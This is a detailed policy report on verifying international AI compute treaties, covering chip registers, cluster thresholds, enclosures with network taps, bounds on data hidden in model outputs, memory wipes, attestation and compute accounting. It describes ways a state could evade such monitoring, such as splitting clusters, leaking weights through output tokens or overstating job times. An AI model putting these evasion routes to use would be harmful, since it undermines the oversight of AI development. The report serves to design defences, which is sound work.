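A register has an entry for each chip, beginning with an identifier assigned at the factory. Manufacturers already put serial numbers on most AI chips, but anyone can copy a printed number onto another board. A secret key inside the chip is harder to forge, because the chip can sign a message with it and an inspector can check the signature. The key has to be on the same piece of silicon as the processor. Otherwise someone could move the part that holds the key to a dummy board and use the real processor elsewhere. The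 register's rules also have to define what counts as one chip, since a single package can contain two processors.

A packaging plant then joins the processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and other companies test the chip and build it into a server. Scher and colleagues propose that monitors follow the chip through all these steps until someone installs it in a declared cluster, and that production stop wherever monitors can't follow it. The buyer and seller should both confirm each sale, because otherwise a seller could report a sale and keep the chips.

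Once a chip is installed, its entry is tied to a location. The draft treaty gives each state 120 days to list the chips in its covered clusters, with their location, type, quantity, network connections and, where available, serial numbers. The state must then update the list at least every 90 days. Moving chips requires 14 days' notice and approval, and inspectors may watch the move. These rules would make it harder to lend chips to another site for an inspection.

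An operator could easily explain missing chips by claiming they had broken. At a site with 100,000 chips, if 5% failed each year (an invented rate), the operator would write off 5,000 a year, enough for more than 300 groups of 16. The treaty therefore counts a broken chip as working until inspectors certify its destruction, and it bans the sale of salvaged parts without permission.

This is feasible mainly because few companies make the chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce high-bandwidth memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines for the most advanced processors. TSMC, which makes almost all of those processors, also dominates the packaging. A few factories are much easier to watch than thousands of buyers, and their records can be checked against each other. Suppose a type of chip needs six memory stacks, and the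 memory makers deliver six million stacks in a year in which the register gains 950,000 chips. The registered chips account for 5.7 million stacks. The other 300,000 could supply 50,000 unregistered chips, unless the packaging plant can show that it spoiled those stacks or still has them in stock. This check applies the nuclear balance equation to a component. It would become less reliable if more suppliers appeared, and Scher and colleagues note that China is already developing its own supply chain.

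A register that begins with new chips leaves out those already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think further work could trace much of the rest, leaving perhaps a million untraced. Scher and colleagues believe that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. They argue that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, so even if new production soon dwarfs the old stock, the unmonitored chips could still be enough for a forbidden training run. Their treaty would therefore require owners to report the chips they have, and authorities would check the reports against several years of sales records.

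### Where does a cluster end?

A legal definition of a cluster has to specify when chips count as working together, using criteria an inspector can check. The usual criteria are the machines' location, the speed of the links between them and their total computing speed.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 provisionally defined a reportable cluster as a set of machines in a single data centre, linked directly or through one another at more than 100 gigabits per second (Gbit/s), with a combined theoretical maximum speed of 10²⁰ operations per second. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed such a cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power to the government.

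In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making this a regular duty. Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* gives the new thresholds as links of 300 Gbit/s or faster and at least 10²⁰ operations per second, with a separate duty to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The proposed rule (Federal Register, 2024) would have required quarterly reports that also covered plans for the next six months. A company that fell below the thresholds would have had to keep reporting until it had confirmed seven times that nothing had changed.

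President Trump revoked the order when he took office, as *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* notes. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, listed the Commerce proposal as unfinished in November 2024 (*Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*), and no final rule appears to have followed.

Whether a cluster crosses the American threshold can depend on the number format used to measure its speed. An H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so 100,000 of them reach 9.89 × 10¹⁹, just short of the threshold. The same chips are about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, which would put them well over it. The draft treaty avoids this problem by using total processing performance, which multiplies speed by the number of bits. An H100 scores about 15,800 in either format.

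The treaty's "covered chip cluster" is any group of AI chips with more computing speed or more memory than 16 H100s. The speed limit is about one six-thousandth of the threshold in the American executive order. Chips form a group if they are in the same place, if their servers are linked at more than 25 Gbit/s in total, or if they are networked to do work together. The executive order instead required both co-location and fast links, so an operator could have escaped it by spreading machines over two buildings or slowing the connections.

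Location is the simplest condition to check, but it is also broad. Scher and colleagues give the example of three servers with eight H100s each in the same building. Read literally, the definition would also cover three unrelated tenants of an office block with one server each, because it does not depend on who owns or controls the machines. It also covers unconnected chips in a warehouse, which is probably sensible, since a stockpile could become a cluster within weeks.

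The speed condition applies to chips in different places. In Sarbakysh and Moskvin's example, chips exchange gradients about every ten seconds. Each exchange would take seven minutes over a 25 Gbit/s link, so ordinary training would become extremely slow. Scher and colleagues add that the limit is faster than internet connections outside data centres, so it doesn't affect ordinary users. The memory limit is aimed at people who try to train across several small groups of chips. Ten chips as fast as an H100 but with 140 gigabytes of memory each would have 1,400 gigabytes in total. This is more than the 1,280 gigabytes of 16 H100s, so the ten chips would count as a covered cluster.

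The remaining condition, that the chips are networked to work together, is the hardest to check because it depends on how the chips are used. Two groups of 15 chips in different cities, joined by a slow connection, become a covered cluster when they start sharing a task and perhaps stop being one when they finish. An inspector who looks only at the equipment cannot tell whether they are sharing a task. The treaty also forbids states from breaking up clusters, hiding them or rotating chips between sites to avoid the rule, but proving a breach would require evidence of what the owner intended or what the chips did.

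### Checking the building

A data centre does better than a cluster on two of the five tests, because its walls give it a boundary and it normally stays in place. Its size is relevant to the risk, and totals add up if the register assigns each chip to one site. Its contents are harder to assess, because one building may house several firms' machines and a training run may use several buildings.

The draft treaty makes the data centre a more useful unit by requiring states to keep all covered clusters in declared facilities. Existing sites with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents can generally stay where they are once they have monitoring equipment, while groups of fewer than 1,000 have to move. Owners keep their chips and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. States would try to keep AI chips separate from unrelated computers, and would have to merge sites further if there were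 too many to monitor. The treaty suggests that inspectors should be able to reach every site within 12 hours of an international airport. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, only this one calls for such consolidation.

Inspectors could begin with the data centre's design. The IAEA publishes guidelines that help builders make nuclear plants easier to inspect, and Scher and colleagues cite this as a precedent. A data centre's operator might submit plans of the halls, power supply, cooling and cable routes before construction, and inspectors would compare them with the finished building. An H100 and its share of the supporting equipment draw about one kilowatt, so if an operator declares 50,000 H100s in a building with power and cooling for 100 megawatts, half the capacity has no declared purpose. The operator may plan to expand, but inspectors would know which halls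 to revisit. Comparing power capacity with declared chips works only if inspectors know the type of chip, since newer models do more computing per watt.

Inspectors could also monitor the perimeter, as they did at the Votkinsk missile factory. They would record every door, loading bay, power line and data cable, and check what passes through. A gate guard would notice a rack of servers, but a single chip fits in a rucksack, so inspectors would still need to count the chips inside periodically. Scher and colleagues expect outside measurements of power, heat and network traffic to give some clues about what a site is doing, but not enough to rule out forbidden training. Their treaty therefore adds monitoring inside the facility, with stronger protection for secrets at sensitive sites.

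### Sixteen chips and two training limits

The size of a covered cluster depends on what the treaty forbids. The treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the 2025 frontier, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP require approval. The developer must show its code and data to the treaty's technical body and use only methods on an approved list, and inspectors from both the United States and China must agree in writing before training starts. Smaller runs don't need approval.

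Sixteen H100s at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, running at 40% of their peak, perform 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. At that rate, they take about 1.6 million seconds, or 18 days, to perform 10²² operations. Reaching the ban threshold of 10²⁴ takes a hundred times as long, about five years. Scher and colleagues get 7.3 days and two years because they assume 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation. The table applies the first set of assumptions to other cluster sizes and gives the date by which the treaty's appendix would place each size under monitoring.

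| H100s in the cluster | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Monitoring begins by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 3 days | 9½ months | Day 100 |
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 9½ months | 79 years | Never |

Starting with the largest clusters makes sense because they could be used to break the rule fastest and are the easiest to find. Scher and colleagues also estimate from data on existing clusters that a small number of sites house most of the chips. But the two-year schedule in the appendix conflicts with Article V of the treaty, which gives states 120 days to find and consolidate every covered cluster. The two-year schedule is probably more realistic.

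The 16-chip limit enforces the ban on large runs fairly well, since few cheaters would wait years for a model that might be obsolete when finished. It does little to enforce the approval rule, because 16 chips outside any monitored site could perform 5 × 10²² FLOP in three months, five times the level that requires approval. Scher and colleagues accept this because they think runs of this size probably pose little risk with today's methods.

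The treaty's limit on further training of existing models looks easier to evade. The draft bans such training above 10²³ FLOP because anyone can download the weights of many powerful models and try to improve them. Sixteen unmonitored H100s would reach that limit in about six months, or in 73 days on the team's own assumptions. Memory would slow some of these runs, because training a large model takes much more of it than using one. Even so, someone willing to wait could break the ban with hardware that nobody has to declare. The team does not discuss this case when explaining why it chose 16 chips. It does say that the chip limit might have to fall to eight, but that would only double the time needed.

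### How other proposals set the line

Three other proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, all from 2025, give thresholds: *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre, and *Building the Pause Button* by Al Ramiah and colleagues. The remaining four cover verification methods and do not specify thresholds.

| Proposal | Licence or monitoring for runs above | Ban on runs above | Licence or monitoring for hardware above | Ban on hardware above |
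|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty | 10²² FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | 16 H100s | None |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s (about 100 H100s) | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s (about 10,000 H100s) |
| Aguirre | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s (about 1,000 H100s) | 10²⁰ FLOP/s (about 100,000 H100s) |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | None | 10²⁵ FLOP | None | None |

The bans on training differ by a factor of 1,000, which reflects disagreement about how much computing is dangerous. For verification, it matters more how each proposal's threshold for clusters relates to its threshold for training runs. At 40% utilisation, the largest cluster that needs no licence under Miotti and colleagues' plan would take about eight years to complete a training run that does. Under Aguirre's plan it would take nine and a half months, and under the draft treaty 18 days. By this measure, the treaty leaves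 the most room for undeclared runs of a size it regulates, although its hardware limit is by far the strictest.

A rule-maker can also work backwards from the run. To make a forbidden run of *F* FLOP take at least *T* seconds on unmonitored chips, the limit on cluster size has to be

*N* = *F* / (*s* × *u* × *T*)

where *s* is the speed of one chip and *u* its utilisation. With H100s at 40% and a margin of one year, a ban at 10²⁷ FLOP allows about 79,000 unmonitored chips in one cluster, and a ban at 10²⁴ allows 79. A government that wants the lower ban therefore has to accept small units. The formula treats each cluster as working alone, and a cheat who managed to combine ten of them would need only a tenth of the time.

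### What smaller units cost

Lowering the limit on cluster size adds sites much faster than it adds computing power. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide that draw more than 10 megawatts, roughly what 10,000 H100s need. About 10,000 to 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts, enough for 100 H100s. Many of these contain no AI chips, but inspectors might have to confirm that before excluding them. For comparison, the IAEA covers a little over 1,300 facilities.

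Smaller units also affect smaller organisations. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would own that many. But a university laboratory or start-up with three eight-chip servers would exceed the limit, and would have to send its machines to a monitored site and use them remotely. A permanent team of inspectors is a modest expense for a company with 100,000 chips, but the laboratory would face many of the same duties, including giving 14 days' notice before moving a server.

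Koopmanschap and Barten argue that lowering the threshold affects some parts of verification more than others. Tracking new chips and monitoring declared ones become more expensive, but both can be done chip by chip, so neither fails at a particular size. Finding undeclared sites becomes intractable, because small ones look like ordinary buildings. Their analysis considers only technical feasibility and assumes that monitoring at declared sites works, which nobody has yet demonstrated at scale. Scher and colleagues also expect the search for undeclared sites to become difficult below about 100 chips, and they chose a limit of 16 partly because lower limits looked unenforceable.

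Progress in algorithms lowers the limit whether or not inspectors are ready. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites research which found that, every nine months, better algorithms improve a model as much as doubling its training compute would. At that rate, in three years one chip could do what takes 16 today. Scher and colleagues use a slightly faster estimate, with the compute required falling threefold each year, which shortens the period to about two and a half years. Single inventions can also cause sudden drops. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute required by a factor of about seven.

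Faster chips add to the problem because a limit in H100-equivalents stays fixed while the machines that reach it become smaller and cheaper. Eventually ordinary buyers will own such machines. A government could raise the limit to exempt these buyers, but better algorithms would be a reason to lower it at the same time. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try. Their treaty instead restricts research into more efficient training and better AI chips, so inspectors would also have to track the work of perhaps tens of thousands of researchers.

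## How can an enclosed group of chips be inspected without exposing its secrets?

An enclosure is a group of chips with a fixed physical boundary, which a cluster otherwise lacks, and with connections to the outside that are all known and monitored. An inspector can therefore draw conclusions about the chips without looking inside them. The chips may compute anything, but a secretly trained model is of little use to its owner until something leaves the enclosure. If every exit has a recorder, and the prover must show which declared job produced each recorded item, then secret work either stays inside or appears as output that matches no declared job.

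This only works if data has no other way out of the enclosure. The Oxford report, *Verification for International AI Governance*, describes how a prover could demonstrate this with methods from nuclear arms control. Inspectors would trace the cables and check that nothing inside can transmit by another route. They would return at random, when equipment changes, or when the verifier is suspicious, and cameras and other sensors would monitor the site between visits. Miniaturisation makes inspection harder because small transmitters are easy to overlook.

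Radio waves, sound and power lines can also carry signals. Cankaya thinks limiting such leaks to less than a kilobit per second is much more achievable than eliminating them, and suggests shielding, power-line filters and added noise. At one kilobit per second, a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years to leak out.

The sensors can expose secrets too. According to the Oxford report, power readings taken a thousand times a second can reveal data from a working chip, though totals over longer periods don't pose the same risk. Cankaya proposes that the radio and sound sensors send the verifier only an alarm.

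### From one server to a whole data centre

The Oxford report considers enclosures of several sizes, including pods (groups of chips with very fast links between them), data centres in shipping containers, and ordinary data centres. A single server could also be an enclosure. The table shows what this would mean for the 100,000-chip site, using 8 chips per server and 256 per pod as examples.

| Enclosure | Number at the site | Work that fits inside | Traffic across the boundary |
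|---|---|---|---|
| Server | 12,500 | Small and medium models | For larger models, intermediate results at every step |
| Pod | About 390 | Inference with most large models | Requests, answers and files; gradients if pods train together |
| Data centre | 1 | Inference and most large training runs | Customer traffic and files; gradients if sites train together |

The enclosure should be large enough to keep the workload's busiest links inside, so that the verifier only has to record the slower ones. For inference, Cankaya suggests pods of a few hundred chips. Chips that share a model constantly exchange intermediate results, but in a pod of this size that traffic stays inside. A large training run spreads over many pods, so the verifier has to either enclose the whole cluster or tap the much faster links between pods, probably by recording random samples.

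Small enclosures leave less room for secret work and make anomalies easier to locate, but a site needs many more of them. The Oxford report says it is impractical to record traffic between all devices because of the volume, and suggests recording at the boundaries of important enclosures. If both the pods and the building have recorders, a message from a pod out of the building is recorded twice, so a cheater has to defeat both systems.

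### Limiting the traffic between enclosures

Limiting the speed of a group of chips' connections lets a verifier restrict what the chips do without recording any content. Suppose an agreement caps a 72-chip machine serving DeepSeek-R1 at 10⁷ bytes per second, ten times what Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate it needs. A single exchange of gradients in training, about 1.34 terabytes, would then take 37 hours. Loading the model's weights, which are the same size, would take just as long if the cap applied equally in both directions, so it would have to apply mainly to outgoing traffic.

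*Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (Kulp et al., 2024), from the American research organisation RAND, proposes a version of this for exported chips. Chips in a "fixed set" can exchange data at high speed only with each other, so a buyer can't combine many small sets into one large cluster.

The larger a fixed set of chips is, the fewer training runs it prevents. At 40% of their peak speed, 256 H100s would take just under four months to perform 10²⁴ FLOP and about 31 years to perform 10²⁶. A set of this size would therefore prevent the largest training runs, but not all the runs that MIRI's draft treaty bans.

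Low-communication training weakens any such speed limit, and the Oxford report assumes as a precaution that developers will be able to train large models across many sites with little loss of efficiency. A speed limit also does not show which model the chips are running or what for. It is cheap and exposes almost nothing, but it can only supplement a record of what the chips send and receive.

### Recording what goes in and out

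A network tap is a device that copies or fingerprints the data passing through a cable. Companies already use taps. Cankaya mentions that Deutsche Börse, the German stock exchange operator, captures its network traffic in Frankfurt with 60 devices. Using taps under a treaty would be harder, because each side would suspect the other of rigging the equipment.

Cankaya and colleagues designed their device for this situation. Cankaya's own working paper then adds the steps that follow a challenge. Taken together, they would handle a customer's question to a chatbot like this:

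1. The question reaches the data centre in encrypted form. A gateway decrypts it and passes it through the monitoring device to the internal network.
2. The device overwrites parts of the data packets that a sender could otherwise choose freely, and releases the packets on a fixed schedule, so that neither the labels nor the timing can carry a hidden message. Where the new values have to be random, the prover and the verifier each commit to a number before either reveals it, and the device combines the two.
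3. The device calculates a cryptographic commitment to the contents of a group of packets. Only this fingerprint goes to the verifier.
4. The chips produce an answer, which leaves through the same device and gets its own fingerprint.
5. The prover keeps the full data, along with a list of what each stretch of traffic contained.
6. Later, the verifier picks fingerprints at random. The prover has to enter the matching data into a secure facility, and fails the challenge if the data is missing or doesn't match.
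7. Computers in the facility reconstruct the exchange, run the declared work again and check it against the rules. They release a result only if the computers that each side trusts agree.

The prover needs to know that the device sends out fingerprints and nothing else. A passive splitter on the outgoing optical fibre gives the prover an exact copy of what the verifier receives, and the prover can recalculate every fingerprint. The simplest splitter is two fibres fused together. It has no electronics that could hide anything, and either side can inspect it under a microscope. The prover also controls a second piece of equipment that re-times the fingerprints, in case the verifier's processor sends extra information through their timing. The verifier checks that equipment with another splitter.

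The prover is responsible for storage. Cankaya and colleagues put the overhead at about 200 bytes for each token (a word or part of a word) that a chatbot sends. If 200,000 chips each produced 2,000 tokens a second, the overhead would total about 7 petabytes a day before compression. They still expect storage to cost a negligible fraction of the cost of a modern data centre.

The fingerprints keep the content secret, but their number could reveal how busy a site is unless the device sends them at a constant rate. A military might object even to fingerprints sent at a constant rate.

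### Getting an answer out of the secure facility

The facility needs much stricter protection than the data centre around it because it handles the plain text of everything the fingerprints conceal, including weights and customers' conversations, and because some of its computers belong to the verifier. A small leak from the prover's servers is tolerable because it is too small to carry out a large model, but Cankaya warns that even a few bits leaked from the facility could matter.

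The working paper proposes at least three separate computer systems, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. They would have different hardware, software and suppliers, so that a single flaw is unlikely to affect all of them. Each runs the same checks on the same data. If they disagree, no result leaves and an investigation begins. Someone could still leak one bit of information by choosing whether to cause a fault, so the two sides would have to agree beforehand how many faults they will accept.

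The facility's answer is as short as possible. If the work complied, the facility might return only the fingerprints the verifier had challenged. If not, it might identify the suspicious ones. Nuclear researchers built similar systems for inspecting warheads. One, CIVET, analyses radiation measurements and shows inspectors only whether the object passed.

Re-running a large model takes fast AI chips, which are too complex for anyone to check fully. Cankaya would have a small, simple computer supervise them. This computer gives the chips the inputs but withholds the output that the prover claimed, then compares the chips' result with that output itself. A rigged chip can't fake a match because it has no access to the claimed output.

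The facility's location is still undecided. If every data centre has its own facility, perhaps no more than three racks, confidential data never has to leave the building, but there are many facilities to guard. A shared facility is easier to guard, but the data has to travel to it. The Oxford report describes a neutral data centre of this kind. Both sides would encrypt the outgoing data with their own keys, so neither could read it in transit. The prover might have to wait for the verifier's key before using a newly trained model. This would give the prover a strong incentive to resolve any discrepancy quickly, but it would also let the verifier delay a rival's product, which might be hard to accept.

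### How much information can stay unexplained?

A re-run can confirm an answer only to the extent that the answer is predictable. Language models usually choose each token partly at random, and small rounding differences between chips can change the choice. A dishonest prover could use this unpredictability to hide data in ordinary-looking answers.

*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, proposes a way to limit how much unexplained data could leave the enclosed chips. The verifier records commitments to the encrypted traffic and later challenges the prover to show that a permitted computation would probably have produced a randomly chosen output from the recorded inputs. The more accurately the output can be predicted from those inputs, the less hidden data it could carry.

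If the permitted computation assigns probability *p* to the token that left the site, then by information theory the token carries −log₂ *p* bits of unexplained information. That is zero bits if the re-run gives the token a probability of 100%, about 0.01 bits at 99.3%, and one bit at 50%. Adding up the bits for all tokens gives a rough upper limit on how much information the prover could have hidden.

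Suppose a site sends out 10⁹ tokens a day, with an average of 0.01 unexplained bits per token. Those tokens could carry up to 10⁷ bits, or 1.25 megabytes, of hidden data a day. At that rate, smuggling out a large model with one terabyte of weights would take about 2,200 years.

The result is much less reassuring for a very large site. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that current methods leave about 0.1 bits per token unexplained. At that rate, a cheat who controlled all the output of 200,000 chips running at full capacity could leak 40 megabits per second, or one terabyte in under three days. At 0.01 bits per token, leaking a terabyte would still take only 23 days. A treaty would therefore need a limit for the whole site as well as for each token, or re-runs that reproduce the output exactly. The team considers hidden data in model outputs by far the largest remaining leak in its design.

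Even the 1.25 megabytes in the example could hold roughly 200,000 words of plain text, so the bound protects much better against someone removing a secretly trained model from the site than against secret work whose useful result is a short document.

The ICML proposal includes three ways of keeping the re-run confidential. The prover could perform the re-run inside an enclosure that the verifier controls, the verifier could perform it inside an enclosure that the prover controls, or a zero-knowledge proof could replace the enclosure. Such a proof shows mathematically that a computation gave a certain result without revealing its private inputs.

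Zero-knowledge proofs are slow, but checking only a random sample of computations reduces the number of proofs needed. Cankaya cites the zkLLM system, which took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 chip to prove a single pass of 2,048 tokens through a model with 13 billion weights. At that speed, 3,200 checks would keep 30 chips busy for a day, which is practical. But the largest models have many times more weights, and the proofs work with whole numbers, so they do not naturally reproduce the rounding on AI chips.

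Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) point out in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that limits on training compute currently depend on developers' own reports. They argue that zero-knowledge proofs could change this, even for the largest models. Cankaya keeps such proofs as a second plan, to replace the secure facility if they mature.

### Wiping the memory

Taps at the boundary can miss work that builds up inside over weeks, such as a model that the prover secretly trains and then uses on the same chips. Periodically wiping the enclosure's memory would force such work to start over. The prover could then reload the permitted models through the taps.

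Amodo Design, a hardware engineering firm, has been testing how a prover could demonstrate that a memory wipe was complete. The firm's *Memory Wipes* describes a method in which the machine fills its memory with numbers that look random, and the verifier then asks for the contents of randomly chosen locations under a time limit. If the prover kept other data in memory, some of the numbers will be missing. The time limit has to be too short for the machine to recalculate a missing number or fetch it from elsewhere. The prover also has to wipe all the memory at once, since it could otherwise move data from one disk to the next ahead of the wipe.

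Sending the numbers over the network would take two to three hours for a rack with 500 terabytes of memory and storage. Amodo instead generates them on the machine from a short seed. Each number depends on earlier ones, so anyone who discarded a number would have to repeat a long chain of calculations to get it back. But generating the numbers this way for 130 gibibytes of memory would take around 61 hours, because the machine would have to calculate about 2,000 times as many numbers as it stores.

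Amodo cut the time by dividing the memory into chunks with shorter chains. A chain only has to be too long for a cheat to complete within the time limit, which Amodo set at one millisecond. Its test processor could complete about 40,900 steps in that time, so Amodo required chains of at least 65,536 steps.

The first full test, on a cheap single-board computer called the Raspberry Pi 5, wiped more than 1,900 megabytes of the computer's 2 gigabytes of working memory and all of an attached solid-state disk. Amodo then ran tests on a server with Nvidia H200 chips and scaled the results up to a compute tray of the newer GB200 system. It estimates that wiping the tray's working memory would take 43 minutes. This estimate corrects the firm's original analysis, which left out part of a security requirement.

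Disks take much longer. The firm filled a one-terabyte disk with an advertised speed of 4,000 megabytes per second. The disk slowed sharply after about 12 gibibytes, and filling it took about an hour and 35 minutes. At this rate, a GB200 system with 15 terabytes of disk space would need about 24 hours. A weekly wipe would take up 14% of the machine's working time, compared with 0.4% for a wipe of 43 minutes. Amodo plans to test whether the machine can write to several disks in parallel, and asks whether a data centre could keep its disks apart from the computing trays.

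A small part of the memory always stays unwiped, because the wiping program needs an operating system and drivers, and some memory holds keys. Amodo thinks it can keep this below one gibibyte in total. That is about a thousandth of the size of a one-terabyte model, but a small model would fit in that space. The firm has not yet worked out how to wipe the network switches, which also have memory.

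### Could rivals trust a chip?

Inspectors could do without much of this equipment if they could rely on the chips' own reports. With attestation, a chip uses a secret key to sign a statement about the software it is running. Attestation already exists for ordinary processors, AI chips and network chips, according to the talk *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) adds that it can prove that nobody has tampered with the code, that the chip has loaded the expected model, and that the work is running in an encrypted environment.

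The same workshop account lists several limitations. The verifier has to trust the chip's designer and manufacturer and how they manage the keys. Protection against sophisticated physical attacks is limited, so the chips would need a guarded enclosure anyway. Current systems are also generally unsuitable for the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes.

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, would place a secure processor next to the AI chip to check its work against agreed rules. The AI chip itself could remain untrusted, so the system could use older chips and chips too complex to inspect. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that a FlexHEG could classify a chip's work without exposing sensitive information about it. The Oxford report treats FlexHEGs as more speculative than confidential computing, which is already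 on sale.

It is disputed whether rivals could ever trust the secure processor. According to the Oxford report, there is no known way to check an advanced chip, with tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers, without destroying it. Destroying a sample isn't enough, because nobody can prove that the remaining chips are identical to it. Two states could supervise the manufacture together, but that would expose some of the industry's most valuable trade secrets. They could also use simpler chips that inspectors can image, but these would be considerably slower.

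Cankaya concludes that the field should give much lower priority to chips that both sides trust. Nuclear researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival states could both accept, and they succeeded only with extremely simple devices. In the working paper's design, each side trusts only its own processors, and the two sides need to inspect only fibres and other parts that contain no logic.

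The Oxford report is less dismissive and recommends combining mechanisms on and off the chip. It suggests that rivals could build verification hardware together, or publish the designs and pay outsiders to find flaws. Baker and colleagues also propose several layers, including taps and power sensors outside the chip, so that a regime need not depend on a single method.

Cankaya's approach seems safer for the United States and China, because a state can check a fibre but not a billion transistors. But it means relying on walls, guards and cameras instead of trusting chips, and the working paper accepts that physical monitoring will be necessary for the foreseeable future. Attestation may well be good enough between allies, or for a company that wants to reassure its regulator.

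### What is ready?

Most of the parts exist in some form, but nobody has demonstrated the complete system. The table draws on Cankaya's component-by-component review from June 2026 and the other work above.

| Component | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Network taps | Commercial products; fast methods for calculating fingerprints | A hardware test of the full design; secure installation and power supply |
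| Removal of hidden signals from traffic | A prototype built from a reprogrammed network switch | A version in simple, fixed circuits |
| Secure facility | Small precedents from warhead inspection | A version for AI; agreement on its location and on tolerable leaks |
| Memory wipes | Raspberry Pi test; trials on an H200 server | Fast disk wipes; a method for network switches |
| Shielded enclosures | Standards for rooms that hold state secrets | Cheap versions for mass production |
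| Zero-knowledge proofs | Demonstrations with models of up to 13 billion weights | Speed; exact treatment of rounding |
| On-chip attestation | Commercial products | Protection against physical attack; support for the largest models |
| FlexHEG | Designs | A version that rivals could both trust |

Cankaya and colleagues simulated the monitoring device in software at about 39 megabits per second, far below the 100 gigabits per second that a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries. They see no fundamental obstacle to reaching that speed, because other researchers have built traffic-cleaning equipment that handles such links. They think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. The Oxford report expects verified rules on data centres as a whole to take a few years of serious effort.

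The latest status report, Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, appeared after leading figures from the major AI developers appealed to the US government in late July 2026 to support tools for pacing AI development. Amodo has an obvious interest in the field's success, but it describes the work as still in progress. It is building a pilot that combines network taps with re-runs of declared work on a rack of H200s. Lucid Computing, a start-up, operates a test site with racks of H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the verification methods. That team controls the test plan and publishes its results, including the failures.

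## Does the declared work account for all the computing done?

Compute accounting treats the workload as the unit. The operator lists every job its chips ran, and the verifier checks whether the jobs add up to the computing the chips could have done. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes the aim as showing that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. The calculation resembles the nuclear balance equation:

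computing available − declared training − declared inference − idle time − overhead = unexplained remainder

"Overhead" here means the time chips spend loading software, saving their state, repeating work after a crash or waiting for repair.

A secret job has no record for a verifier to test. But if the accounts must cover every chip-hour, anyone hiding a job has to either leave a gap or fill it with a false record. Balancing the accounts is meant to expose the gaps, and random checks the false records.

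### A balance sheet for one site

Over 90 days, a site with 100,000 H100s has 216 million chip-hours available. Its accounts might look like this (the entries are invented):

| Entry | Million chip-hours | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Available | 216 | Chip register and installation dates |
| Declared training | 90 | Training records, with re-runs of samples |
| Declared inference | 80 | Network records and request logs, with re-runs of samples |
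| Idle time | 20 | Power meters |
| Overhead | 15 | Job logs and repair records |
| Unexplained remainder | 11 | None |

The available hours are the most reliable entry, because inspectors can count chips. Baker and colleagues suggest measuring the total actually used with sensors such as power meters. A busy chip draws much more power than an idle one, so meters should reveal working chips that the operator says are idle. They are less useful for measuring how much arithmetic a busy chip does, because the same amount of electricity can go with very different amounts of computing. A chip that writes an answer one token at a time spends much of its time fetching weights from memory, whereas training keeps its arithmetic units busier.

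Baker and colleagues say it is an open problem to predict how efficiently a given job should run on a given cluster and how much power it should draw. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* expresses doubt that inspectors could classify a state's work from power readings alone if the state were trying to disguise it. Temporary access to the code would help, because inspectors could record what known jobs look like.

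For inference, the verifier can multiply the number of tokens in the logs by the computing each token needs. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) uses the standard estimate of two FLOP per token for each active weight (many large models use only some of their weights for any one token). A request of 6,000 tokens to a model with 100 billion active weights takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, or three seconds on an H100 running at 40% of its peak. The estimate is too low for very long texts because it leaves out the work of relating each token to the earlier ones.

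Accounts in chip-hours avoid some of these estimates, but an operator can overstate how long a job took. Suppose it reports that the declared training ran at 30% of peak speed when it ran at 40%. The training then took 67.5 million chip-hours instead of the reported 90 million. The other 22.5 million are enough for 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP of secret work, twice what the unexplained remainder would allow, and this work would not show up in the balance. A verifier therefore needs to find out how fast each job should run, perhaps by timing a short re-run on the same type of chip.

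### Useful and hardware FLOP

Training code often performs the same operation twice on purpose. As the model processes data on the forward pass, it produces intermediate results that the backward pass needs to calculate corrections to the weights. Storing all these results takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard some and recalculate them later.

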